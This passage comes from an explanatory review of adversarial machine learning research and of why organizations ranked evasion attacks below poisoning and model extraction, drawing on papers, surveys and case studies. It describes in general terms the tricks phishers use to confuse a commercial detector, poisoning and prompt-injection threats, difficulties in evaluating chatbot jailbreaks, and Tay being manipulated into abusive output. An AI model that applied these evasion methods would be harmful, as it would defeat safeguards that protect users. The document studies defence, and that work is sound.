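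Finally, researchers studied small perturbations to compare machines with people. Models are more accurate than humans on some tasks, yet a small computed change to the input can reduce them to random guessing, far below any human. This suggests that models reach their answers differently from people, which ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal.

Researchers link small perturbations to real security by arguing that a secure model must at least withstand them. A real attacker usually has more freedom than the formula allows, so a model that fails under tiny changes should also fail under larger ones. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and accept that passing the test doesn't make a model safe, but they think a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for these defences,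 likewise treats robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

Failing a small-perturbation test is convincing evidence that a model can be fooled in practice when the real attacker knows and controls at least as much as the test assumes, but not always otherwise. For example, a network intrusion detector receives features that depend on one another, and a small change to their values may not correspond to any traffic that anyone could send. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* makes this point while still calling gradient-based attacks "a powerful research tool".

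Security specialists have another reason to study attacks that nobody has carried out yet. A defender who only reacts to attacks stays exposed to new ones, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers and defenders reacted to each other. Spammers added random noise to their images to get past filters, and defenders then built filters that learned to recognise spam images by their visual features. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) recommends that designers simulate attackers before they release a classifier, identify the most relevant threats, and prepare countermeasures.

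That argument is a good reason to study attacks early but a weak reason to study small perturbations in particular, because designers who follow it would begin with the most relevant threats. Preparing in advance is also not always better. The 2014 work notes that, in some abstract models, a defender who keeps learning from past attacks can compete with one who prepares in advance.

### Which attacker has to hide the change?

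Gilmer and colleagues made the main objection in 2018, from inside the field. Many papers justified defences against small perturbations as security measures, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to keep the change small. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a real product or service to match each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
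|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that seems normal to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

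The usual formula most closely matches an attacker who must stay undetectable, and they found no compelling example of one. A subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can use an obvious one.

They also examined attack scenarios from other papers. In one, a driver alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. The misreading would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, whereas a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. In another, a fraudster alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger sum. The bank would reverse the payment sooner, because the image of the cheque would not match the amount. Carlini and colleagues, who defend this kind of research, concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

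An attacker can also submit unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on such inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues then tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had broken within its perturbation budget. When they altered only background pixels, the digits stayed recognisable but the model got none of them right. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which produced an error after a median of six tries and required no access to the weights. The model's robustness did not carry over to these changes. This was only one model on one simple set of images, but it had been the best available reason to hope that a solution to the toy problem would carry over.

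Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to count ordinary errors. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. A simple gradient-based attack quickly finds an error on most undefended models. He proposed choosing a model based on how often it is likely to face attackers. In one comparison he worked on, a defended model was worth the additional ordinary errors only if attackers who kept to the norm bound were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold is hard to meet for a photo app and easy for a spam filter, although spammers don't keep to a norm bound.

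Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers working on small perturbations either to study a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security. The next year, Carlini and colleagues set out two such reasons, the worst-case test and the comparison with people. Doubts about the security reason persisted. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems. In his talk, Carlini urged colleagues to study content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, where outsiders don't know the model and can submit few queries, because these conditions would expose the limits of existing tools.

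### What language models changed

Researchers moved towards studying realistic attackers once chatbots came into wide use. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this made progress harder to define, achieve and measure. They don't consider the older work a success either, because robustness to small perturbations remained largely unsolved after a decade.

With an image classifier, a researcher could say that no pixel may change by more than 8 steps out of 255 and that the attack succeeds if the label is wrong. Attacks on a chatbot usually aim at "harmful" output, which has no formal definition, and the attacker may type anything. Even a request to repeat a harmful sentence would count as a success, though it reveals no new weakness. Reading thousands of answers takes time, so researchers often have another language model judge them. That model can misjudge answers,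 an attacker can fool it, and a defence built on a similar filter will score well because both make the same mistakes. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other teams may be unable to repeat an experiment.

The same difficulties affect some of the threats that organizations ranked above perturbation attacks. A rigorous poisoning experiment compares a model trained on tampered data with one trained on clean data, and a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. Membership inference has become hard even to define, because developers rarely disclose their training data and the same material appears in many places. A model may reproduce the plot of *Harry Potter* after training on reviews but not on the book itself. In prompt injection, the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making an assistant send an email, but a fair test needs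 a realistic imitation of the assistant's tools and accounts. An academic group with a modest budget can study perturbations thoroughly but may be unable to do the same for poisoning on the models that matter most.

Rando and colleagues consider the opposing view that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved on from toy problems. They agree that demonstrating an attack on a vaguely defined problem can be valuable when the harm is clear. But they want researchers to state in each paper whether their goal is security or scientific understanding, and for scientific understanding they prefer small, precisely defined problems. They argue that if researchers can't solve those, there is little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

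Ease of measurement is a better argument for studying precisely defined problems in general than for the norm bound. Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could also set limits on attacks against chatbots, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. Attacks would still be easy to measure, and the problem would be closer to a system that companies use.

### Datasets, leaderboards and closed systems

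Perturbation attacks also suit the way academics work and publish, because a computer can score the results. Mądry and colleagues released their code and publicly challenged other researchers to attack their digit and photograph models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest, meant to speed up research, that ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence. It ranked attacks by how often they fooled the defences, and defences by how many images they classified correctly. *RobustBench* compares models by one number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. A student with a public dataset and a modest computer can try to beat that number. Researchers have no equivalent score for how well a company protects its model weights from its own staff.

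Gilmer and colleagues thought the large number of papers showed how much clear rules encourage follow-up work. In a talk, Carlini divided research into work that identifies new problems and work that solves known ones, and placed most of adversarial machine learning in the second group. Broken defences didn't slow publication, since each break gives one team a paper and another team a reason to propose a replacement. Piao and colleagues say that industry and academia both benefit from this cycle.

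Zhang adds that attacks are easier to publish than defences, because an attack only has to make one model fail once, while a defence has to withstand every attacker, including those who adapt to it. In Zhang's sample of cited papers, attacks outnumbered defences by 4.6 to 1 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and by 10 to 1 and 17 to 1 at two others. A review of black-box perturbation attacks cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper. However, four leading general AI conferences had slightly more defence papers than attack papers, and the sample depends on which topics the reviews covered. The incentive Zhang describes would favour attacks of any kind, so it helps explain why vision researchers produced so many perturbation attacks but not why they preferred them to poisoning or theft.

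Lack of access also explains part of that preference. Apruzzese and colleagues, who think researchers should pay more attention to what attacks cost, say that commercial systems open to security research are hard to find and realistic imitations are hard to build. They describe the findings of the papers they reviewed as "still significant". Companies often do little to encourage outside research. Piao and colleagues found that, of 264 companies selling AI products, 36% had no channel for reporting a security flaw, only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Without a reporting policy, a researcher who probes a product may also lack protection from legal action.

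Companies rarely publish their own defences, as Zhang points out, so academics often can't tell which problems industry has already dealt with. Stolen weights and leaked customer records are even harder to study from outside, because the victim usually keeps the evidence.

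## The case that organizations were right: attackers choose cheaper methods

Real attackers may have little use for perturbation attacks, in which case the organizations that ranked these attacks low judged their risks well. Apruzzese and colleagues, who work at universities, Meta and two security companies, make this case in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The seminar had opened with a talk on how practitioners see these attacks.

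### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Attackers want an outcome, such as stolen money or a spam message that reaches its readers. A model's error helps them only if it brings that outcome closer.
2. They take the cheapest route to the outcome, and they don't attack at all if the cost exceeds the gain.
3. Computing a perturbation is seldom the cheapest route.
4. Defenders also have limited budgets, so they should spend first on the attacks that are most likely.

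Attackers clearly care about outcomes, and researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes succeed without causing a model error. Many systems shrink a picture before a model processes it, and an attacker can build a large picture that turns into a different one when shrunk. The model labels the small picture correctly, but the attacker has still fooled the system. In another experiment, researchers made real self-driving cars stop for a flat image of a person, because the developers had set the cars to be cautious about anything with a human outline.

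The claim about cost comes from ordinary security practice, where a defence doesn't have to be unbeatable if it makes an attack cost more than it earns. Apruzzese and colleagues add that an attacker's gain need not equal the victim's loss. If a classifier's failure would lose a company a million dollars, a thief might still earn very little by causing it. This reasoning fits criminals who want money better than it fits a government or someone with a grudge.

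Most of the disagreement is about whether computing a perturbation is expensive. In a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the costly part is building the attack tool, not computing the perturbation. The tool has to produce many different attacks with "no obvious watermarks", meaning no shared pattern that would let a defender block them all at once. He also asked why a company should prioritize perturbation attacks when many more common attacks already get past detection.

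Berlin's answer makes the argument depend on what attackers do now, which could change even if the mathematics doesn't. Someone has to pay for the tool only once, and if they share it, later attackers pay almost nothing. Attackers would also have more reason to use computation if defenders learned to stop the cheaper methods.

Apruzzese and colleagues also qualify the advice to defenders. They estimate how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's gain against the cost, but likelihood is only one part of risk, so an unlikely attack can still deserve a cheap defence if it would do great harm. They also accept that researchers may study attackers who know everything about a model, even if companies have more urgent problems.

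Many practitioners already reason this way. In the interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), seven of 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models. One described common criminals who commit fraud through gaps in the AI or the processes around it, probably without knowing that a research field studies what they do. These interviews show that the view is common, but not that it is correct. For evidence that it is correct, Apruzzese and colleagues turned to three cases.

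### The pages that confused a phishing detector

They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, and they found no incident involving gradients. Because the database will miss attacks that nobody noticed, they also asked a leading security company for data from a product in use.

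The product detects phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to collect passwords. It uses several image classifiers, such as one that identifies the logo and another that looks for a login form. Together they produce a confidence score, and when that score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, the system sends the page to a human analyst.

In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse a classifier. The other 4,500 or so were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo or Netflix had changed the background of its page.

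The researchers then worked out what had probably confused the detector on each of the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
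| Masking part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Many of the tricks stop software from reading the text in an image. Phishers have used them for decades, and none requires knowledge of the detector.

This is good evidence that crude methods can trouble a modern commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody computes perturbations. The researchers looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain, so their sample excluded the most successful attacks of any kind, which would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless. Attackers also couldn't inspect the detector, and could learn its verdict only by subscribing to the product and waiting for their page to appear on a blocklist. This would have made a gradient-based attack difficult, so the result may not apply to models with public weights. Even if none of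 the 100 pages was made using gradients, a sample of that size can't rule out such pages making up as much as about 3% of those that left the detector uncertain.

There is also no reliable way to tell from the page whether an attacker computed a change or guessed well. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only certain way to know would be to ask the attacker. In their slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients, answer "We cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could settle the question.

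Other researchers still rely on the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites it for the point that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that the most practical attacks against these detectors are "blind" changes, which attackers make without knowing or querying the model. The lack of evidence is less convincing because investigators can't reliably recognize a gradient-based attack.

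Attackers can also compute an attack on a model without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically altered inputs. This attacker follows nearly the same procedure as a gradient-based one but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper could therefore be true even if attackers used methods close to those that researchers study.

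### Facebook's four layers

Research papers on spam usually imagine a single classifier that allows or blocks a message and tells the sender at once. Facebook's system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with the help of a co-author at Meta, has four layers of defence:

- The automation layer checks whether a script or a bot is acting instead of a person.
- The access layer checks whether the account is genuine, or fake or stolen.
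- The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from a normal user's, such as acting too fast or contacting unusual people.
- The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a deep learning model that detects nudity.

A spammer has to get past all four layers, and a perturbation attack works only on the last. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each layer independently stops half of all attempts. One attempt in 16 would then succeed. A perturbation that always beat the last layer would raise this only to one in eight, so a spammer who wants to do better has to work on the other layers too.

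The system also makes the last layer hard to study from outside. The automation layer blocks the kind of rapid querying that some black-box attacks rely on, and a blocked spammer usually doesn't know which layer blocked them. A separate component then decides whether to ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to prove they are human or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post on different occasions. Layers also share information, so an account that seems slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit.

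This account comes from the company that runs the system, and it gives no figures for how many attacks each layer stops. It also fits spammers better than some other offenders. An ordinary user who posts forbidden images from a real account gets through the first three layers without deception, so only the content classifier can catch the images. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach this layer to be small and to come from real users. A perturbation could help those users if they knew how to make one.

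### What a contest showed about cost

In 2021, organizers from the security industry gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants had to alter each page's code so that it looked the same but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could query the detectors as often as they liked, but if teams had the same number of successes, the one with fewer queries ranked higher. Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

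Researchers often measure an attacker's effort in queries, and by that measure the winning attack took the least. Apruzzese and colleagues checked the dates and found that the winning team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, made its last submission on day 42, the final day. The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but was the first to fool every detector, on day 12. The winners therefore spent up to 84 person-days, and the third-placed contestant at most 12. The figure of 84 overstates the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see how others did.

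The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack the copy, a standard research method that takes many queries. They dropped the plan when they saw that the leader at the time had used only a few hundred queries. Instead, they used their knowledge of how web pages work to make sophisticated changes to the pages' code. The third-placed contestant also relied on expertise.

The contest supports the claim that skilled people can beat detectors without gradients. But its rules rewarded using few queries, which a criminal with unlimited access would have no reason to do. The fourth-placed team automated its attack, which used 9,982 queries but probably took little human work, perhaps the least of the four. A real attacker who could send thousands of queries unnoticed might copy that team rather than the winners.

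Research papers don't show which method is cheaper, because few of them measure cost. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% didn't mention economics. Only three gave a cost in money, and those figures covered expenses but not people's time. Papers on attacks usually counted queries, and papers on defences counted lost performance. The claim that computing a perturbation is seldom the cheapest route is plausible and consistent with the three cases, but nobody has priced the alternatives and compared them.

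### Attacking the system around the model

Facebook's layers make an attacker's work harder, but a system with many parts also has more places to fail. Microsoft researchers with full access to machine learning products that had millions of users report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the answers of several models. For example, if a model meant to reject invalid inputs let one through, the next model would receive a kind of input it had never trained on and behave unpredictably, which could also reveal to an attacker how the system worked. Making each model more accurate did not fix such errors.

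They concluded that unsophisticated attacks were "more probable and just as hard to defend against" as perturbation attacks. This supports the organizations' ranking, but the simpler attacks are not necessarily easy to stop.

Some of their findings suggest defences that don't require a stronger model. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew the code and the weights, so a system can stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Objects designed to fool a camera often worked in only some frames of a video, and a system could treat this inconsistency as a sign of attack. The researchers also found it easier to leave a model unchanged and put separate filters in front of it, because engineers can replace a filter quickly when a new attack appears. A filter that is itself a model may have the same weaknesses, though, and the researchers knew of no tests of whether one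 input could fool both the filter and the model it protects.

The evidence is one team's experience, and the paper has no counts of the attacks the team tried. According to the paper, designers preferred to hide how their systems worked, and publishing the weights makes stronger attacks possible. So a company that depends on secrecy may find that an attack it considered impractical becomes easy after a leak.

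### When a more robust model pays for itself

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that the drawbacks of training a robust model mean most companies should not do it yet. They recommend that companies first look after the infrastructure around a model, including how they maintain, check and deploy it. Conventional security measures can also address some attacks. For example, cryptographically signing a training set helps show whether anyone has tampered with it.

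Their case rests on a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c and an error caused by an attacker costs k. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The expected cost per input is then:

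ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp

robust model: [c(1 − p) + kp](1 − A + z)

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when z = Ap. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model is therefore worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the computation needed to train it, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount.

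The result changes quickly when attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. Suppose the robust model loses five points of accuracy and 1% of inputs are still attacks. By the same formulas, the robust model becomes worthwhile once an error caused by an attack does more than 5.5 times the damage of an ordinary one. Raff and colleagues give bank loans as an example where the difference could be far greater. An honest customer who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court can order them to, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

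The assumptions favour the robust model, because real robust models still fail against many attacks. This makes the advice against robust training safer for a company with few attackers. But the calculation treats p as fixed, and attackers may turn to an undefended model once they find it easy to fool. Raff and colleagues also have no measured attack rates for typical companies, so "most" is a judgement. The advice is most convincing for an internal model that customers don't use and least convincing for a fraud detector.

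### How much access attackers really have

If attackers seldom use perturbations because they lack the access and the time, the same limits may apply to other attacks studied in academic research. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared six attacks with the systems of 271 practitioners surveyed between April and July 2023. Participants reported what a third party, meaning someone outside the company and its clients, could access. The table shows how many participants had systems that gave third parties the access each attack needs, and lists evasion separately for attackers with and without the model's weights.

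| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see answers | 37.3% |
| Model extraction | Submit inputs and see answers | 35.3% |
| Evasion without the weights | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Property inference (learning general facts about the training data) | Read the weights | 4.8% |
| Backdoors | Reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
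| Evasion with the weights | Read the weights and submit inputs | 4.1% |

These shares are slightly too low because about a quarter of participants left at least one of the main access questions blank. The margin of error is about six points, so the differences among the top three shares, and among the bottom four, could be due to chance.

Evasion using the model's weights, which let an attacker compute a gradient directly, was possible on only about one system in 25. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues. But direct access for poisoning was almost as rare, and poisoning was the attack organizations feared most in 2020. Evasion without the weights was possible about as often as model extraction, which the same organizations ranked well above perturbation attacks. Access therefore explains why companies might worry little about gradients, but it doesn't explain the rest of their ranking.

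Researchers also tend to assume generous conditions for the attacks that organizations ranked higher. Of the survey's 16 poisoning papers, taken from an earlier review, 13 had the attacker change between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the others assumed more. But 30.3% of the survey's participants used no public training data, and 20.4% took less than a tenth of theirs from public sources. An attack that needed to change only 5% of the data could reach about 41% of the systems, assuming the attacker could alter that much of the public data and nobody checked it.

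Model extraction also often needs more queries than organizations allow. Of 40 extraction papers, only five needed fewer than 100 queries, and 26 needed more than 1,000. But 36.5% of participants allowed outsiders no queries, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. Most published black-box evasion attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, a limit that fewer than 5% of participants set. The mismatch the paper describes here matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, and about 16% of participants set no limit. In all, roughly 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries.

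For about 4% of participants, outsiders could already obtain the model itself, which makes extraction pointless. Some privacy attacks are similarly pointless, according to the paper, because the training data are already public. Apruzzese and colleagues' reasoning also implies that someone who can download a model, or persuade an employee to copy it, has no reason to send it 100,000 queries.

The survey does show an easier route to poisoning and backdoors. Of the participants, 48.1% took a third-party model and trained it further on their own data, and 88.8% used open-source code. An attacker could tamper with the shared model or code instead of reaching each company's data, so concern about the supply chain is more reasonable than the low figures for direct access suggest. Public models may also help perturbation attackers, who could compute gradients on one and try the resulting inputs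 on a company's adapted version, although these attacks do not always work on the adapted model.

Access did not depend on how much participants knew about AI security. Companies seem to restrict access for other reasons, perhaps because of their business or product, so much of their protection may be accidental. A company could make several of these attacks possible by offering its internal model to customers, without anyone treating that as a security decision.

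The survey's participants came mostly from Europe and North America. The researchers excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results describe organizations that build machine learning systems better than those that buy them. Participants also reported only the access they knew about. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password could reach the training data and weights of a system its owner had described as closed.

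## The case that publicity, law and unfamiliarity shaped the ranking

The case for the organizations' ranking assumes that they were judging how much access attackers have, what they want and what their methods cost. But many respondents knew little about attacks on machine learning, and they may instead have named whatever had been in the news, whatever the law penalizes or whatever their company already guarded. If so, the ranking is better evidence about the respondents than about the attackers.

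### What respondents knew about the attacks

Only five of the 28 organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Even if all five chose poisoning, about half of the ten picks for poisoning came from organizations without that knowledge. Twenty-two of the 28 said they did not secure their machine learning systems, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. One interviewee called attacks on the organization's models an "unknown unknown".

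Many security analysts also expected popular libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be safe against these attacks already. The interviewers thought this was perhaps because analysts used to ordinary software assume that companies as large as Google and Facebook have tested what they release. But testing a library removes errors in its code, while a model's weakness to perturbation attacks comes from what it learned, so a developer can use an error-free library and still train a model that is easy to fool.

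Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) found similar gaps among individuals. For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, they surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020, most of whom worked in Europe. The survey described four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 24% of participants had heard of none of them. About two thirds called it important to secure their models, but they knew no more about threats and defences than the rest. The 83 were among 1,471 people who clicked on the survey link. People who finished an unpaid survey about security were probably more interested in it than most, so practitioners in general may have known even less.

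Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the causes. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on Upwork, a freelancing website, without mentioning security, and interviewed each for about 80 minutes. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Participants mostly learned what a project, a degree or their employer's compliance training required. The compliance training covered passwords and phishing, but no participant had come across attacks on models in it. The one participant whose assigned work included such attacks worked for a defence contractor. Freelancers may know less than permanent staff about how a company protects its systems, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

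None of the 21 monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, which might reveal a poisoned model but would probably miss a few well-made evasive inputs. A practitioner's report of never having seen such an attack is therefore very weak evidence that none took place.

### Tay and the fear of poisoning

Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning caught organizations' attention "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with users, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that it had denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a female game developer. Microsoft apologized in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

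Only part of what happened to Tay was poisoning. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a post on the message board 4chan had urged users to flood the bot with abusive language. Many of them told Tay to "repeat after me", and it did. Another report in the database, based on a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, attributes many of the worst ones to this copying, which requires no change to the model. Tay made other remarks without being told to repeat them. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, it answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. This is closer to poisoning, because the bot seems to have picked up the language from people feeding it abuse.

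Tay could plausibly lead a company to think of poisoning first, since people tend to overrate dangers they can easily picture, but the direct evidence is thin. One medium-sized financial technology company that used machine learning to recommend products told the interviewers it worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". Siva Kumar and colleagues don't quote any other organization that mentioned Tay.

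In the later survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues didn't name the attacks, yet poisoning still ranked first. The reasons participants gave most often concerned their own applications and the performance of their models. Three participants said they had already encountered the attack. Memories of Tay may have influenced some of the others, but a company that depends on its training data would have reason to worry about tampering even without the publicity.

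### The reasons practitioners gave

Grosse and colleagues asked for a short reason after each rating, and two researchers sorted the replies separately. The counts below include only labels on which both agreed, and one reply could have several. The replies about backdoors come from a shorter version of the survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), *Why do so?*. The table shows why people rated an attack as irrelevant:

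| Attack | Replies | Attacker lacks access | Doubts about the attacker | Doesn't apply to their use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 51 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Evasion | 49 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Backdoors | 49 | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| Membership inference | 45 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Model extraction | 40 | 7 | 3 | 13 |

Practitioners who dismissed evasion mostly thought that an attacker couldn't reach the data or would gain nothing, which matches the argument that attackers choose easier methods. But people dismissed poisoning for the same reasons about as often. These replies help explain why some practitioners worried about neither attack, but not why the group rated poisoning higher.

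Some of the reasons also rest on a misunderstanding. One participant dismissed evasion because the company used multifactor logins, access controls and encryption to stop people altering its data. These measures would stop an intruder from changing stored files, but a customer who can submit inputs can attempt evasion without breaking in. In the survey of 271 practitioners described earlier, about a third of the systems let outsiders submit inputs. Five more replies about evasion referred to training data, which evasion doesn't change.

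Six participants rated evasion relevant but thought it was a fault in the model, not a security issue. One wrote that "it may be a case of overfitting", meaning that the model had learned its training examples too closely to handle new inputs well. Grosse and colleagues label such reasons "impact on safety", their term for unintended failures, and they use the same label nine times among the reasons for rating poisoning relevant. Some of the concern about poisoning may therefore have been about ordinary bad data.

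Respondents also seem to have judged privacy attacks and theft by what they could lose. Of the 45 people who explained why membership inference was relevant, 21 described it as a data breach, and only four showed they understood how the attack worked. The most common reason for taking model extraction seriously was the loss of intellectual property, with eight replies. Five more mentioned a competitor's profit and four financial loss. Weight theft would cause the same losses. When participants named security challenges without prompting, seven mentioned protecting intellectual property and only one model extraction.

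Siva Kumar and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the low ranking of attacks on physical objects, such as a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign. The organizations found these attacks interesting, but none chose them, possibly because none made physical products such as cars or drones. That would be a sound reason, unrelated to ignorance, but it doesn't explain why only two organizations picked perturbation attacks on digital inputs. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity companies, and many of those probably had malware or intrusion detectors to protect.

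### Attacks on models and ordinary break-ins

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which described the seven practitioners who doubted attackers' motives or abilities, was an early version of *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* by Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022). They interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant drew the steps of a machine learning project on a shared digital whiteboard and marked where someone might attack it. The interviewers then described particular attacks and asked how they would apply to the project.

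Participants often started by discussing an attack on a model and ended up describing an ordinary break-in. One said evasion would require the attacker to know "which keys we use", meaning access keys. Another thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the model, although attackers can often poison a model by submitting data as ordinary users. A third heard "backdoor" and thought of malicious software packages. Participants still distinguished attacks on models from conventional security threats, though. All 13 who mentioned any defence named conventional ones such as passwords and encryption, but only eight mentioned anything that would make attacks on a model harder. Several of those eight had adopted the measure for other reasons, such as improving accuracy by having people check the data.

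Mink and colleagues describe two errors that this confusion can cause. One participant's company offered its models to outsiders over the internet, and he thought an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, when anyone who could query the models could try. Another worked on models that predicted credit scores and property prices from sensitive financial data, and clients could query them. This participant expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, but a client with permission to query them is already past that team's defences.

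This confusion makes the rankings harder to interpret. Someone who thinks poisoning requires a break-in may rate it by how much they worry about break-ins. A high rating for poisoning and a low one for evasion may then reflect how easily each description brings an intruder to mind.

### Whether knowledge changes the ranking

If unfamiliarity shaped the ranking, people who know more should rank the attacks differently. Grosse and colleagues compared 40 participants who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning with the 99 who did not. The informed group was more concerned about every real attack, but not about the invented one. A few participants rated the invented attack as highly relevant, which suggests that some people will worry about almost any attack a researcher describes. Most did not, so careless answers explain little of the ranking.

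Greater concern about all the attacks need not change their order. But people who reported more knowledge of machine learning in general were more concerned about evasion and membership inference, and no more concerned about the other attacks, including poisoning. This is the best evidence that unfamiliarity lowered evasion's rank.

Two problems weaken the evidence that knowing about attacks makes people worry about them. The participants rated their own knowledge, and Bieringer and colleagues found that such ratings could mislead. One interviewee who reported high knowledge thought poisoning affected only neural networks. Another reported none but correctly explained how someone could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results. Grosse and colleagues also note that worry may lead people to study the subject, rather than knowledge leading them to worry.

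The survey by Boenisch and colleagues provides more direct evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause. In 2020, the year the Microsoft interviews appeared, its 83 participants were about equally familiar with all four attacks, including poisoning and evasion. A survey of that size could have missed a modest difference, but if poisoning had come first mainly because fewer people had heard of evasion, a gap should have been visible.

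*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds little. It reports a survey of 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Respondents with an education in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while an education in machine learning made no clear difference. With 12 people and six such comparisons, one or two of the links could easily be due to chance. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether privacy education or privacy work experience mattered.

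Eight of the 12 had worked with neural networks and chose the attack that best described the threat to them. Five chose poisoning, two chose changes to the input and one chose reverse engineering. If all three answers were equally popular among professionals, one of them would still get five or more of the eight votes about 26% of the time. The result fits the earlier rankings but would be very weak evidence on its own.

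### Pressures that exist without any attack

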